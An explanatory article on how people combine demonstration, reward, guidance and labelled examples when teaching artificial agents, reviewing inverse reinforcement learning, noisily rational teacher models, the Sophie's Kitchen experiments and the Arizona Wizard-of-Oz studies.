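# How humans combine demonstration and reward when teaching artificial agents

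## Demonstration, reward and how human teaching is studied

People can teach a robot or software agent by demonstration, performing a task while the agent records what they do. They can also watch the agent try the task and tell it whether it did well, which researchers call evaluative feedback or human reward. Many learning methods accept only one of these signals, but a person teaching a robot may well want to use both.

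Household robots are one practical reason to build machines that people can teach. A robot vacuum cleaner needs a flat floor and a start button. Chernova and Thomaz (2014) point out in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* that a button would not be enough for a robot that tidies a kitchen, because every household keeps its dishes in different places and has its own rules, such as keeping a certain knife out of the dishwasher because it rusts. Manufacturers cannot program all of this in advance, and most owners do not know how to program, so owners would have to teach the robot.

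### A cup, a rug and a table

Suppose a floor is divided into squares, and a robot has to carry a cup of coffee to a table four squares east of the robot. A rug covers the three squares in between, and the rest of the floor is bare. The owner does not want coffee on the rug.

A *state* is the situation the robot is in, here the square it occupies. An *action* is something it can do there, here moving north, south, east or west. A *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward function* scores states and actions, which defines what the robot should achieve. One that fits the owner's wishes might give 10 points for reaching the table and subtract 1 for every step and 2 for every rug square. The straight route has four steps and three rug squares, so it earns 10 − 4 − 6 = 0. Going around (north once, east four times, south once) takes six steps and earns 10 − 6 = 4.

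If a programmer writes those scores into the task, they are an *environment reward*, like the score in a video game. The robot can then use *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries actions, sees what scores they get, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time.

Evaluative feedback can be positive or negative, like reward, but *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes the two by their source. The reward function belongs to a particular environment, while evaluative advice comes from somebody observing the agent. This matters because an observer's feedback can change. The programmed score for stepping around the rug stays the same, but an owner may praise the robot's first detour and stop once it does it every time. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging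 Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe an experiment by Pilarski and colleagues (2011) in which a reinforcement learning algorithm treated a trainer's marks (+0.5 or −0.5, with silence as 0) as environment reward. The agent learned useful policies from consistent trainers and worse ones as the feedback became inconsistent.

### Two ways to learn from a demonstration

The owner can also take the controls and steer the robot around the rug. This is recorded as six pairs, each a state and the action the owner chose there. The robot can copy the actions or try to work out the reason for them.

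Copying is called *behavioural cloning*. The algorithm treats the pairs as labelled examples and learns to predict the action from the state. This can work well. Zhang and colleagues recount a case in which researchers mounted cameras on a hiker, labelled each image of the forest trail with the direction the hiker walked, and trained a quadrotor that then flew down the trail. But the examples cover only the places the demonstrator went. A robot that drifts one square off the owner's route has no example for its new state, so it is more likely to err there, and the errors compound.

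*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which the owner's route scores at least as well as the alternatives. Most such algorithms start with an arbitrary policy, compare its behaviour with the demonstration, revise the estimated reward function, and run reinforcement learning to get a better policy. They repeat this until the robot behaves much like the demonstrator. This takes a lot of computation, because each round involves solving a complete reinforcement learning problem. But the inferred reward function can still be useful when the room changes. If the owner moves the rug, a robot that has inferred a penalty for rug squares can plan a new route, while one that has cloned "north, then east" keeps walking around a bare patch of floor.

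Many reward functions explain the same six moves. The owner may care about the rug, or may like the robot to keep to the north side of the room. Even a reward function that gives every route the same score fits the moves, since no other route scores higher than the one the owner took. To choose among these explanations, the robot needs more demonstrations, prior assumptions, or a different kind of signal.

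### How much a signal can carry

A demonstration can carry more information than a judgment of the result. If an agent chooses among four actions at each of six steps, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, so a demonstration that picks out one of them carries at most log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. A single good/bad mark on the whole sequence carries at most one bit.

Those figures are upper limits, and it is easy to read too much into the one for the demonstration. If the robot already knows that the cup must end up on the table, only 36 of the 4,096 sequences remain possible, so the demonstration can convey about 5 bits at most. Only two of the 36 avoid the rug, one passing to the north and one to the south. An owner with no preference between them still has to pick one, and that arbitrary choice gives the robot information about the owner's actions but not about the goal. A teacher can also give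 feedback on every step, which raises the limit for feedback to six bits on the same trip.

Teachers can mark behaviour that they could not perform themselves, an advantage that counting the bits in a mark does not measure. Zhang and colleagues compare the evaluator to a sports coach, who is useful despite usually being unable to match the athlete. They cite work by Warnell and colleagues (2018) in which agents trained on human feedback outperformed their trainers. The trainer's skill at the task therefore need not limit the agent's, though the trainer's skill at judging still might.

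A mark lacks detail. From "bad" after a trip across the rug, the robot cannot tell which step was at fault or what it should have done instead. It is also unclear what the mark measures. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, list three readings that existing systems use: a reward, a target for the robot to predict, or a measure of how much better or worse the action was than the robot's current policy. The choice of reading matters when the owner stops praising the detour. If a mark rates the action itself, silence means the detour has lost its value, but if it rates the action against what the robot usually does, silence is expected because the detour is now usual. Silence is ambiguous in any case, and Zhang and colleagues report that one research group could change its meaning by giving trainers different instructions.

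### The noisily rational teacher

Teachers also slip. An owner with a joystick may clip the rug by accident, and a robot that took every move as intended would conclude that rugs are fine to walk on. The usual remedy is to model the person as *noisily rational*, someone who picks better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply one formula to many kinds of teaching signal. For a demonstration it reads

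$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{reward function}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{total reward}).$$

To turn the right-hand side into a probability, divide it by the sum of the same expression over everything the person could have done instead. The number β (beta) describes how reliable the person is. At β = 0 all options are equally likely and the behaviour reveals nothing. As β grows, the best options take up more and more of the probability, and in the limit the person never errs. The robot then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

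$$P(\text{reward function} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{reward function}) \times P(\text{reward function}).$$

In the cup example, suppose the robot gives even odds to two reward functions. In one the rug matters (−2 per square, so the straight route earns 0 and the detour 4). In the other it does not (the straight route earns 6 and the detour still 4). To keep the sums short, let the owner choose only between the straight route and the northern detour. The probability that the rug matters then depends on what the owner did and on the β the robot assumes:

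| Assumed β | After the owner goes around | After the owner crosses the rug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 66% | 30% |
| 1 | 89% | 2% |
| 3 | 99.8% | less than 0.001% |

The right-hand column shows the danger of assuming too high a β. If the crossing was a slip, a robot that assumes β = 0.25 is misled but can recover, while one that assumes β = 3 has almost ruled out the true reward function after a single mistake. More generally, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also simulated teachers in small grid worlds and compared a fixed β of 1 with a value fitted to each teacher. They fitted β using a short calibration phase in which the teacher gave feedback five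 times on each of four reward functions that the robot already knew. With very noisy teachers, the fitted value gave much better results, close to those of a robot that knew the true β. They recommend choosing a low β when no good estimate is available.

In this model, which signal is better to ask for depends on β, so the count of 12 bits against one can't settle the choice alone. Ghosal and colleagues found that when β is low, asking a person to choose between two behaviours gives the robot more information than a demonstration does, even if the person is equally reliable at both. At higher β, the demonstration gives more information.

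### Signals between showing and judging

In a *preference comparison*, the owner chooses between two behaviours, such as two routes the robot has shown. An *instruction* states which action to take ("go north"), often to correct an error. *Guidance* steers the robot's next action without performing it, for instance by pointing at the bare floor. Researchers use these terms differently. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) notes that "guidance" could broadly cover every form of interactive teaching, and treats suggesting a single action as one special type. Baraka and colleagues sort the common signals into demonstration, evaluation, correction and ranking. In their scheme, a spoken instruction can deliver a correction, and a preference comparison is a ranking of just two behaviours.

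Jeon and colleagues compare several of these signals in a grid world that also has a rug, where the robot must learn how much weight to give to avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options, and the set determines what the robot can learn. If two routes both end at the goal and the owner prefers the one that avoids the rug, that choice rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration is implicitly a choice among all possible routes, including ones that miss the goal and ones that graze the rug, so it gives information about all three weights.

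The same treatment gives a sensible reading of punishment, which is that the robot did worse than the person *expected*. The comparison is with an expected route that the robot may never have seen. The treatment also helps with instructions such as "Do not go into the water". A robot could obey this one by standing still forever, but an owner who wanted that would have told it to stand still.

### Studying teachers with a hidden person

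All of this describes what a learner could infer if people taught in the way the model assumes. Whether they do is hard to test, because an experiment with a real learning system records only the signals that the system accepts. If a robot accepts only presses of a "good" or "bad" button, for example, the experiment can't show whether its owner would also have demonstrated the task.

A *Wizard-of-Oz study* gets around this by having a hidden person, the *wizard*, control some or all of a system's responses while participants believe the system is automatic. The name comes from L. Frank Baum's novel, in which the wizard turns out to be a man behind a curtain working a machine. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz*, Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves (2020) trace the practice to work on airline ticket machines in the 1970s. Early users had plainer names for it, such as "experimenter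 in the loop". The psychologist John F. Kelley coined the present term around 1980 as a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University. In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, Kelley (2018) recalls that a real curtain hung between wizard and participant.

*An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Office Information Applications* describes how Kelley built an appointment calendar that people with little or no computer experience could use by typing ordinary English. Kelley first acted as the wizard, simulating the whole system himself. He used the sentences he collected to write a simple language processor, then let 15 more people use it, stepping in unseen whenever it failed and extending its dictionaries after each session. By the end, it needed very little help. Six new participants then used the program without a wizard, and it handled between 86 and 97 percent of their requests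 correctly, depending on how strictly correctness was judged.

Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg make the best argument for using the method to study learners that do not yet exist, in *Wizard of Oz Studies*. People speak differently to children, to foreigners and, presumably, to computers, so recordings of people talking to each other are a poor guide to how they will address a machine. Recording people with today's machines does not solve this for the next generation, because those users have already adapted to today's limits. A simulated machine avoids both problems if people believe it is real. Making it believable takes work, because people type slowly and make small mistakes that computers do not. Dahlbäck and colleagues gave their wizard, the person simulating the machine, menus of ready-made replies that came to about forty pages of text.

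*Prototyping an Intelligent Agent through Wizard of Oz* (1992) reports an early use of the method with a teachable agent. People taught a simulated assistant called Turvy to do text-editing tasks by demonstrating actions and by pointing at or talking about the relevant data. *Watch What I Do* explains that Turvy was a researcher hidden behind a screen, playing an apprentice with little background knowledge and a limited grasp of language. The researchers had written down beforehand what they thought a real program could manage. Without some such restriction, a wizard interprets the lesson with a human's understanding, and participants end up teaching a person. Turvy's users taught simple tasks easily and used much the same commands as one another, but they did not reliably point out which features of the data mattered unless Turvy asked.

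## The Sophie's Kitchen experiments on teaching by reward

In Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, then at the MIT Media Lab, players trained a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake by sending it rewards. Players could attach a reward to a particular object, and the game logged their choice even though the learning algorithm ignored it. The game could therefore record some of the signals that a working learner cannot use, without needing a hidden person, and these logs give some evidence of what players meant.

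Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use the object it is holding on another one. It can hold only one object at a time. To bake the cake, it has to put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), lists a successful sequence of 28 actions. Random exploration is unlikely to find it. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that the game has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt and send everything back to the shelf.

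The player gives Sophie a reward between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up for a positive value or down for a negative one. A green or red bar on the screen shows the size, and releasing the button sends the reward. Sophie keeps working in the meantime. If the player starts the drag on an object, the reward is about that object; otherwise it is about the situation in general.

### One update with numbers

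Sophie learns by *Q-learning*, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm stores a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates how much reward will follow from taking that action there, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, the game leaves a short gap for the player's reward and then revises the number for the action Sophie has just taken:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

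Here r is the reward, s′ is the state Sophie has reached, and the "max" term is the highest Q-value among the actions available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. Thomaz used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. The game also supplies environment rewards of −1 for a disaster and −0.04 for each state short of the goal, the latter to encourage short sequences.

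Suppose Sophie tips the flour into the bowl. The current estimate for that action is 0.20, the best action in the new state has an estimate of 0.40, and the player sends +0.5. If r is the player's reward minus the step penalty, it is 0.46. The term in brackets is 0.46 + 0.75 × 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.56, and 0.3 times that is 0.168, so the estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.368. Without the player's reward, it would have risen only to 0.218.

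The update treats the player's reward like the environment's and always applies it to the action just taken, so players have no way to comment on the next action.

### Rewards for things Sophie had not done yet

Eighteen people came to the lab for the first study. They had some experience with machine learning, which they rated at 3.7 out of 7 on average. The researchers told them they could only send Sophie feedback, not instructions. The players trained Sophie for as long as they liked. An experimenter then tested whether Sophie could bake the cake alone and paid each player between $5 and $10, depending on how far it got.

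Thomaz and colleagues count 17 of the 18 participants as successful. That count seems to include four people whose sessions were cut short by a software error, because the researchers restrict some of their analysis to "the 13 individuals that finished the complete task".

If players had used object rewards as feedback, those rewards should have concerned the object Sophie had just handled. For eight players, fewer than half of them did. This doesn't establish what players meant by the others, so the researchers looked for a situation with only one sensible reading, and chose the one where Sophie faces the shelf with an empty bowl or tray on it. No good sequence involves putting an empty bowl back on the shelf, so praising it there presumably means "pick this up next". Praise for the flour on the shelf could instead be feedback, because some players had Sophie put things away after use, as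 Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) note in an earlier article, also titled *Socially Guided Machine Learning*.

According to the logs, 15 of the 18 players gave rewards of this kind, and well over half gave a substantial share of their bowl and tray rewards this way. In interviews, many players likewise said they had used object rewards to show Sophie what to use next, or had tried to and found that it didn't seem to work.

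Rewarding an object could not have told Sophie to pick it up, because the algorithm credits the reward to the action Sophie has just taken. If Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf, all its estimates are still zero, and the player sends +1 to the empty bowl to request it, the update raises the value of putting down the eggs to 0.3 × 0.96 = 0.288 and leaves the value of picking up the bowl at zero.

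The interface probably encouraged these anticipatory rewards. Clicking on an object resembles pointing at it, and the instructions described the click as "this is what I'm talking about", which fits a request as well as a judgment. The study also can't show how often people try to steer the agent with a plain good/bad button, because the record of a general reward doesn't show what it was about.

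The requests that players described in their interviews fit the evidence better than another possible explanation, that players were judging what they thought Sophie was about to do. In the first study, Sophie gave no sign beforehand of which object it would choose. People do judge intended actions in other settings, such as when they scold a dog that is about to misbehave. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* extends TAMER, a system that learns from human feedback, to accept such judgments, so that a robot can learn to avoid a catastrophe without causing one first.

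### More praise than criticism, and more feedback over time

On average, 69.8 percent of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so her improvement doesn't fully explain the imbalance.

Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. Players may have been encouraging Sophie as they would a person, and some said they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on negative reward because it seemed to have no effect. A Q-learner that receives −1 lowers its estimate of the action's value, but its behaviour need not change until it returns to the same state, which can take a long time.

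Players gave rewards more often over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected feedback to decline as people got used to the task. The average was 0.77 rewards per action, and many players approached or passed one reward per action. In interviews, players said they gave more rewards once they realised the rewards were helping. Several described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. This is a fair description of a Q-learner, whose progress shows mainly when it restarts after a failure and passes through familiar states again. However, the increase in rewards over time did not suit the algorithm, because Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than late ones.

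By contrast, many people tried object rewards at first but had stopped by the last quarter, having correctly noticed that attaching a reward to an object made no difference. This makes it hard to learn from logs how people would like to teach. People stop sending a signal that the learner ignores, so low use late in training is weak evidence that they didn't want it.

### A separate channel for guidance

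The next version of the game let players guide Sophie's next action, which many had tried to do through reward. Right-clicking an object drew a yellow square around it, which meant "pay attention to this". Sophie now waited 1.5 seconds before each action. If a guidance message arrived, Sophie chose at random among the available actions that involved the object. Otherwise, Sophie chose in the usual way. Players still used the left button to reward the action Sophie had just taken, but the researchers removed object rewards.

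At the start of the game Sophie has seven options: picking up any of the five objects, or turning left or right. A click on the bowl leaves only one of them. Guidance can therefore be almost as specific as an instruction. It also helps the player teach by reward, since the player can get Sophie to take a good action and then praise Sophie for it.

Thomaz first measured how much guidance could help in ideal conditions by training 20 agents herself on a simplified task, ten with reward alone and ten with reward and guidance. She then compared a group of ordinary players who could give only reward with a group who could also give guidance. The test statistics imply that there were 28 players in all.

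| Measure | Players with reward only | Players with reward and guidance | Change for players | Change for the expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 | −49% | −30% |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 | −55% | −39% |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | −38% | −48% |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | −41% | −45% |
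| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | −50% | −40% |
| Time spent in useful states | 60.3% | 72.4% | +12 points | – |

A state is "useful" if it lies on a path to the finished cake that never revisits a state and is at most 25 percent longer than the shortest path. All differences between the two groups of players were statistically significant (p < 0.01, one-tailed).

These gains are large, given that players had only a sentence or two of instruction about the yellow square. They don't show that players preferred guidance to reward, since the second group had both. It is also unsurprising that extra information about the right action helps a learner that would otherwise guess. The first study gives a stronger reason to think that people want a way to guide the agent, because players tried to steer it after the researchers had told them they could not.

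*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that using human feedback as guidance generally gives the best performance and user experience. It also notes that the learner needs a model of its environment to know which actions lead to the state a person proposes. Sophie's Kitchen makes this easy because every action except turning is labelled with the objects it involves. A robot in a real kitchen would have to work out whether someone pointing at a bowl wants it lifted, filled or washed.

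### Showing uncertainty

If players adjust their teaching to what they can see of the learner, showing them more of it should improve their teaching. Thomaz tested this with an online version of the game. Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object involved in each action it rated about equally good, so it looked at several objects when it was uncertain and only one when it was confident. More than 75 people played, some with the gaze and some without, and all could give reward and guidance.

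With gaze, players gave a larger share of their guidance when Sophie needed it. The share given when Sophie was uncertain was 36 percent without gaze and 48 percent with it, and the share given when Sophie was certain was 85 percent without gaze and 79 percent with it. Thomaz counted Sophie as uncertain when it had three or more equally good options and as certain when it had three or fewer, so moments with exactly three count in both groups and the percentages add up to more than 100.

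The effect may be partly due to timing. Each look takes a second, so Sophie also waits longer when uncertain, which gives players more time to click. In the version without gaze, the wait was always the same. A fairer comparison would have made Sophie wait longer when uncertain in that version too. The comparison also measured only when people gave guidance and did not test whether Sophie learned faster because of it.

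### Undoing a mistake

Another change addressed the suspicion that players thought Sophie was ignoring their criticism. After a reward below −0.25, the algorithm updated its estimate as before, but Sophie also reversed its last action if it could. It put down what it had just picked up, or turned back the way it had come. It could not reverse using one object on another, such as mixing flour into batter.

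Ninety-seven people played the game online, with or without this response. With it, average failures fell from 6.9 to 4.4, failures before the first success from 6.4 to 3.9, and actions before the first success from 209 to 165. Total actions needed to learn the task fell by 12 percent, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.095, one-tailed). The online game was easier than the lab version, with at most five options at a time, so these numbers are not comparable with those in the table.

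An agent with the undo response treats criticism as partly about the future, taking it to mean that the last action was wrong and that it should go back. In the same thesis, Thomaz gave a physical robot, Leonardo, a different response. When Leonardo tries a task it has learned and the teacher says "not quite", it stays where it is and waits for the teacher to talk it through the remaining steps. Both responses are reasonable. A teacher presumably wants the first when the attempt has gone off course and the second when it has merely stopped too early, but an agent can't tell which is the case from a number between −1 and 0.

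Neither response explains the surplus of praise. The researchers hypothesised that people were using some of the rewards to encourage Sophie. If so, the surplus should disappear from the task reward once people can give encouragement separately. They planned a version that would distinguish "That was good!" from "Doing good Sophie!", and MacQuarrie (2012), summarising Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 journal article *Teachable Robots*, reports that positive and negative rewards evened out when players could direct a reward at Sophie itself. This supports the encouragement hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a learner that treats every positive reward as feedback on its last action will misinterpret much of the feedback people give.

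### Guidance is still not demonstration

The experiments show that players wanted to influence what Sophie did next, and that they did better when they could. They do not show that people want to combine reward with demonstration, because players had no way to demonstrate. A demonstration would supply the whole sequence of actions, whereas the yellow square only selects an object, and Sophie still chooses and performs the action. Players cannot use the square to suggest turns, which make up ten of the 28 actions in Thomaz's example sequence, or to show the order of the steps beyond the next one.

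*Supervised autonomy for online learning in human-robot interaction* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) tested a version of the game that was closer to demonstration. In a rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen, 40 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning, taught Sophie in two ways, for three sessions each. One was Thomaz and Breazeal's combination of reward, guidance, gaze and undo. In the other, Sophie looked at the object or place it was about to use and waited two seconds, and the player could let it go ahead or click on a different object or place for it to use instead. Players gave no explicit rewards in this version. The program assigned +0.5 to actions the player commanded and, treating inaction as approval, +0.25 to actions the player let pass.

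With this control over every action, players taught better policies in less time and with fewer failures. In the first session, the median teaching time was 9 minutes, compared with 16 for reward and guidance, and players rated the work as less demanding. Only a few people managed to teach the full task with reward and guidance. Even an expert following the best possible strategy averaged 3.2 failures per session that way, compared with none under full control.

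That low success rate is surprising given the 17 out of 18 in the original study, where players could not use guidance. The rebuilt learner was weaker because Senft and colleagues deliberately left out the part of Q-learning that passes value back from later states to earlier ones, so that Sophie would learn only from the teacher. Reward for the finished cake therefore could not raise the value of the earlier steps. This probably hurt reward and guidance more than full control, which lets the teacher put the right action into each state directly. Senft and colleagues also capped each training session at 25 minutes, while the original players had no time limit. The comparison is good evidence that commanding actions teaches this task efficiently, but weaker evidence of how badly reward performs.

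A player who commands every step produces much the same record as a demonstrator, but does so one correction at a time, in response to what Sophie proposes. Neither version of the game let players perform the whole recipe and then judge Sophie's attempts, so neither could show whether people who can demonstrate a task still use rewards to teach it.

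## The Arizona Wizard-of-Oz studies of teaching with several signals

A group at the University of Arizona built an interface that let people demonstrate a task, label examples and reward the learner, in any order. *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues, 2011) describes the main study, in which 12 people used the interface to teach a simulated drone to find cargo boats. A hidden person played the drone's part, as in the two earlier pilot studies. As a group, the participants demonstrated throughout the session but seldom gave rewards, and they gave most of those near the end.

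### Why they hid a person behind the learner

The work was part of Bootstrapped Learning, a programme run by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. The programme aimed to build an "electronic student", software that people who can't code could teach much as they would teach each other.

In 2008, Dewayne Perry of the University of Texas at Austin studied how people would teach an electronic student by having them teach an early one called Mable, with a person as the interface between Mable and the teacher. As soon as teachers noticed how little Mable could handle, they reduced their teaching to something closer to programming. *Fall 2009 Human-Instructable Computing Wizard of OZ Studies* (Morrison, Fasel and Cohen, 2010) reports that this happened in every transcript Perry collected.

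The teachers had adapted to the machine, which was the problem Dahlbäck and colleagues had pointed out. The Arizona group therefore wanted a student without Mable's limits, and in 2009 a person had to play that role.

In the pilots, the wizards were volunteers who did not know the task beforehand and had to learn it from the teacher. This makes them better stand-ins for a learner than a researcher who already knows the answer, but they still had an adult's grasp of language and of what people usually want. Grant, DeAngelis and colleagues (2011), in *Towards Evaluating Human-Instructable Software Agents*, name this greater understanding of meaning as an important difference between human and software learners, along with the software's perfect memory.

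### Building a wall in Wubble World

Wubble World is a three-dimensional simulation in which characters called wubbles walk around and move blocks. Six pairs of volunteers used it from separate rooms. One person in each pair was the teacher and believed that a computer program controlled the other wubble. Both could type in a chat window and highlight, pick up and put down blocks, so the teacher could demonstrate as well as explain.

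The teacher had to get the student to build a wall and hide behind it, out of an observer's sight. The wall needed a base of small red blocks with a long blue block on top. The lesson included a concept (line of sight), a rule (red blocks first) and a procedure (building the wall).

Teachers mixed their signals freely. In one session, the teacher asked for a red block "between tree and me like this", had the student add more blocks, typed "good", and then gave a rule that the blocks should be close together. Once the blocks formed a wall, the teacher used it to explain what a blocked line of sight was. Teachers seldom announced where a procedure began or ended. Kaochar and colleagues note that teachers switched between "block", "box" and "cube" without explaining that the words meant the same thing.

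Teachers gave some demonstrations after verbal instructions had not been enough. In another session, the teacher told the student to push a block softly into line, and the student asked how to push softly. The teacher answered, "I will try to do it". Later, the same teacher thought of using a long blue block to push several red ones at once, asked whether the student wanted to watch, and described each step while doing it. A recording of the movements alone would not have included those remarks, such as the advice to stand in line with the middle of the blue block.

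The transcripts show that in three of this pilot's six sessions the student could not read everything the teacher wrote, although Kaochar and colleagues present the pilot as free-text teaching. The chat program let through about 80 common words and scrambled the rest, so that "wall" always arrived as "jurs". If the student guessed a word correctly, the program stopped scrambling it. Morrison and colleagues did this to imitate a learner that has to pick up vocabulary during the lesson.

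The scrambling left some words intact, including "yes", "no", "good" and "bad", so teachers could still give simple judgments clearly. In the first scrambled session, 17 of the teacher's 53 messages during the wall-building were just "yes", "no" or "good", although several of these answered the student's questions.

The same session shows how badly labelled examples can mislead a student. The teacher spent about half of it on line of sight, which reached the student as "line of kigrt". The teacher would stand somewhere, ask "can you see me?", and tell the student whether that counted as being in line of sight. This was a sensible method, but the student began to talk about being "near" the line of kigrt and moving closer to it. When the teacher asked whether he or she was in line of sight, the student replied, "you are not on the path". The student had apparently taken the phrase for a place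 on the ground, and many of the examples fitted that guess too. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, since many reward functions explain one demonstration, and here it arose even with a human learner.

### Charlie the pirate

Free text produced rich lessons, but some sentences were too complex for any learner of the time. The researchers also expected most real teachers to work with a physical robot, or at least without a character of their own in the simulated world. For the second pilot, they used Charlie, a small wheeled robot with a gripper and a sensor arm, and restricted what it could say.

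The teacher stood at a table with Charlie and some foam blocks, typed instructions, and could also point at the blocks or move them. The hidden student watched through two webcams from behind a partition and controlled the robot. Charlie's task was to find treasure, which could only be in purple blocks marked with the number 2. Charlie could not see numbers, so it had to read them with the sensor. It then had to turn the block over to hide the treasure from a rival pirate.

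Kaochar and colleagues report on five pairs. In two, the student could not reply, while in the other three it could choose from a few stock replies, such as "Yes", "I didn't understand" and "I'm finished". Teachers interleaved their signals in both conditions. When the student could not reply, they taught much as Perry's teachers had, walking Charlie through the task and only occasionally stating a condition. When it could, their sentences were simpler than in Wubble World, but they asked more questions and ran small tests of what Charlie knew.

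The comparison is between two pairs and three, so the difference could easily come from the individual teachers. The transcripts can't be used to check this, because the robot replies in all five Charlie sessions that Morrison and colleagues print.

Teachers may give commands even to a student who can reply. In one session the teacher typed "go forward", "stop", "arm down" and "grab block", and kept returning to such commands for most of an hour. Charlie, the student, answered "I didn't understand" ten times. After several failed attempts to ask whether the sensor had found anything, the teacher asked "how do you feel about this block?" and Charlie answered "Two". From then on the teacher used Charlie's "feelings" to state rules, such as grabbing a block if Charlie felt 2 about it. In another session, where Charlie usually answered "OK" or gave the right colour, the teacher explained why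 a pirate would want treasure and made pirate noises. What teachers learn from the replies about the student's competence may matter more than the student's ability to reply.

This would fit another pattern that Kaochar and colleagues found in both conditions. Teachers made their instructions more complex when Charlie followed them correctly and simpler when it made mistakes. One teacher began with "find purple" and then asked "what number?" as a separate step. When Charlie did not understand "hide number", the teacher switched to "flip the triangle". About 18 minutes into the lesson, after several successes, the teacher combined the steps into "find purple triangle, if number is 2 flip triangle". The last assignment was "play the whole game".

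The same teacher once replied "wrong number" when Charlie had correctly found a 2, then took this back 45 seconds later, saying "my mistake, the last number was good". A learner like Sophie's would have lowered its estimate straight away and could not have undone the change, because it has no signal for "ignore what I said before". A robot that assumed a high β, the reliability of a noisily rational teacher, would have been misled especially badly.

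Both pilots probably encouraged testing. The Wubble World teachers were told to check that the student had learned each concept, and Charlie's teachers knew the robot would have to do the task alone at the end.

### Teaching a drone to find cargo boats

For the main study, the group replaced open conversation with an interface called BLUI, the Bootstrapped Learning User Interface. The student was now the control system of a small unmanned plane in a realistic flight simulator. The wizard flew the plane with the help of an autopilot, so teachers only had to specify where it should go.

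The teacher had to get the student to find every cargo boat in a stretch of water, take a radiation reading of each and generate a report. The water also held fishing boats. Teachers knew the right answer because they had printed maps with every boat labelled and knew which property distinguished the two types. The plane had a wide-area camera to spot boats, a high-resolution camera to show details such as a cargo hold, and a radiation sensor that worked only at short range.

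BLUI offered three main ways to teach:

- **Demonstration.** The teacher commanded the plane through a series of steps and marked them as a procedure, either by announcing its start and end or by highlighting earlier commands on a timeline. The teacher could present the series as a good example or a bad one.
- **Labelled examples.** The teacher pointed at an object on the map and named it, for instance "cargo boat". The student had to work out what the objects with that name had in common.
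- **Reward.** The teacher sent one to three happy faces or one to three frowning ones. The teacher could also tell the student that it had achieved a goal.

After an introduction to the interface, the 12 participants taught for 30 minutes on average. Seven said they had managed to communicate with the student, two said they mostly had, and three said they had not. Most participants gave demonstrations. Two used only demonstrated procedures, while some others used only labelled examples. Labels alone could teach the student which boats carried cargo, but not that it should take a reading and file a report.

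Reward was the least used of the three signals. Kaochar and colleagues also divided each session into three phases and worked out when teachers used each signal. The last column below, added here, gives the smallest whole numbers of uses that would produce their percentages.

| Signal | First third | Middle third | Last third | Smallest counts that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | 32.34% | 34.73% | 32.93% | 54, 58 and 55 (total 167) |
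| Labelled examples | 33.90% | 38.81% | 37.29% | 20, 17 and 22 (total 59), if 38.81 should be 28.81 |
| Reward | 7.50% | 30.00% | 62.50% | 3, 12 and 25 (total 40) |

Each percentage is a share of that signal's own uses. The 62.5 percent is the share of all rewards that came in the last third of the session, not the share of teaching in that third that was reward. On the smallest counts, teachers would have used 102 signals in the last third, including 25 rewards and 55 signals that were part of demonstrations, so demonstration would still have been more than twice as common as reward.

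The percentages in the row for labelled examples add up to 110, so the row contains an error. A single wrong digit would explain it, because changing the middle figure to 28.81 makes the row add up to 100 and fit a total of 59 uses exactly. Either way, labelling did not decline as the session went on.

The true totals could be multiples of the smallest ones, such as 80 rewards instead of 40. If there were 40, teachers gave an average of about three each in half an hour, and all 12 together gave three in the first third. Kaochar and colleagues call the shift towards later reward significant but report no statistical test. If each of the 40 rewards were independent and equally likely to fall in any third of the session, a split as uneven as 3, 12 and 25 would occur about once in 10,000 sets. But rewards from the same person are not independent, and two or three enthusiastic teachers could have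 given most of the late ones. It is fairly believable that teachers shift towards later reward, but the size of the shift could change a lot with another 12 people.

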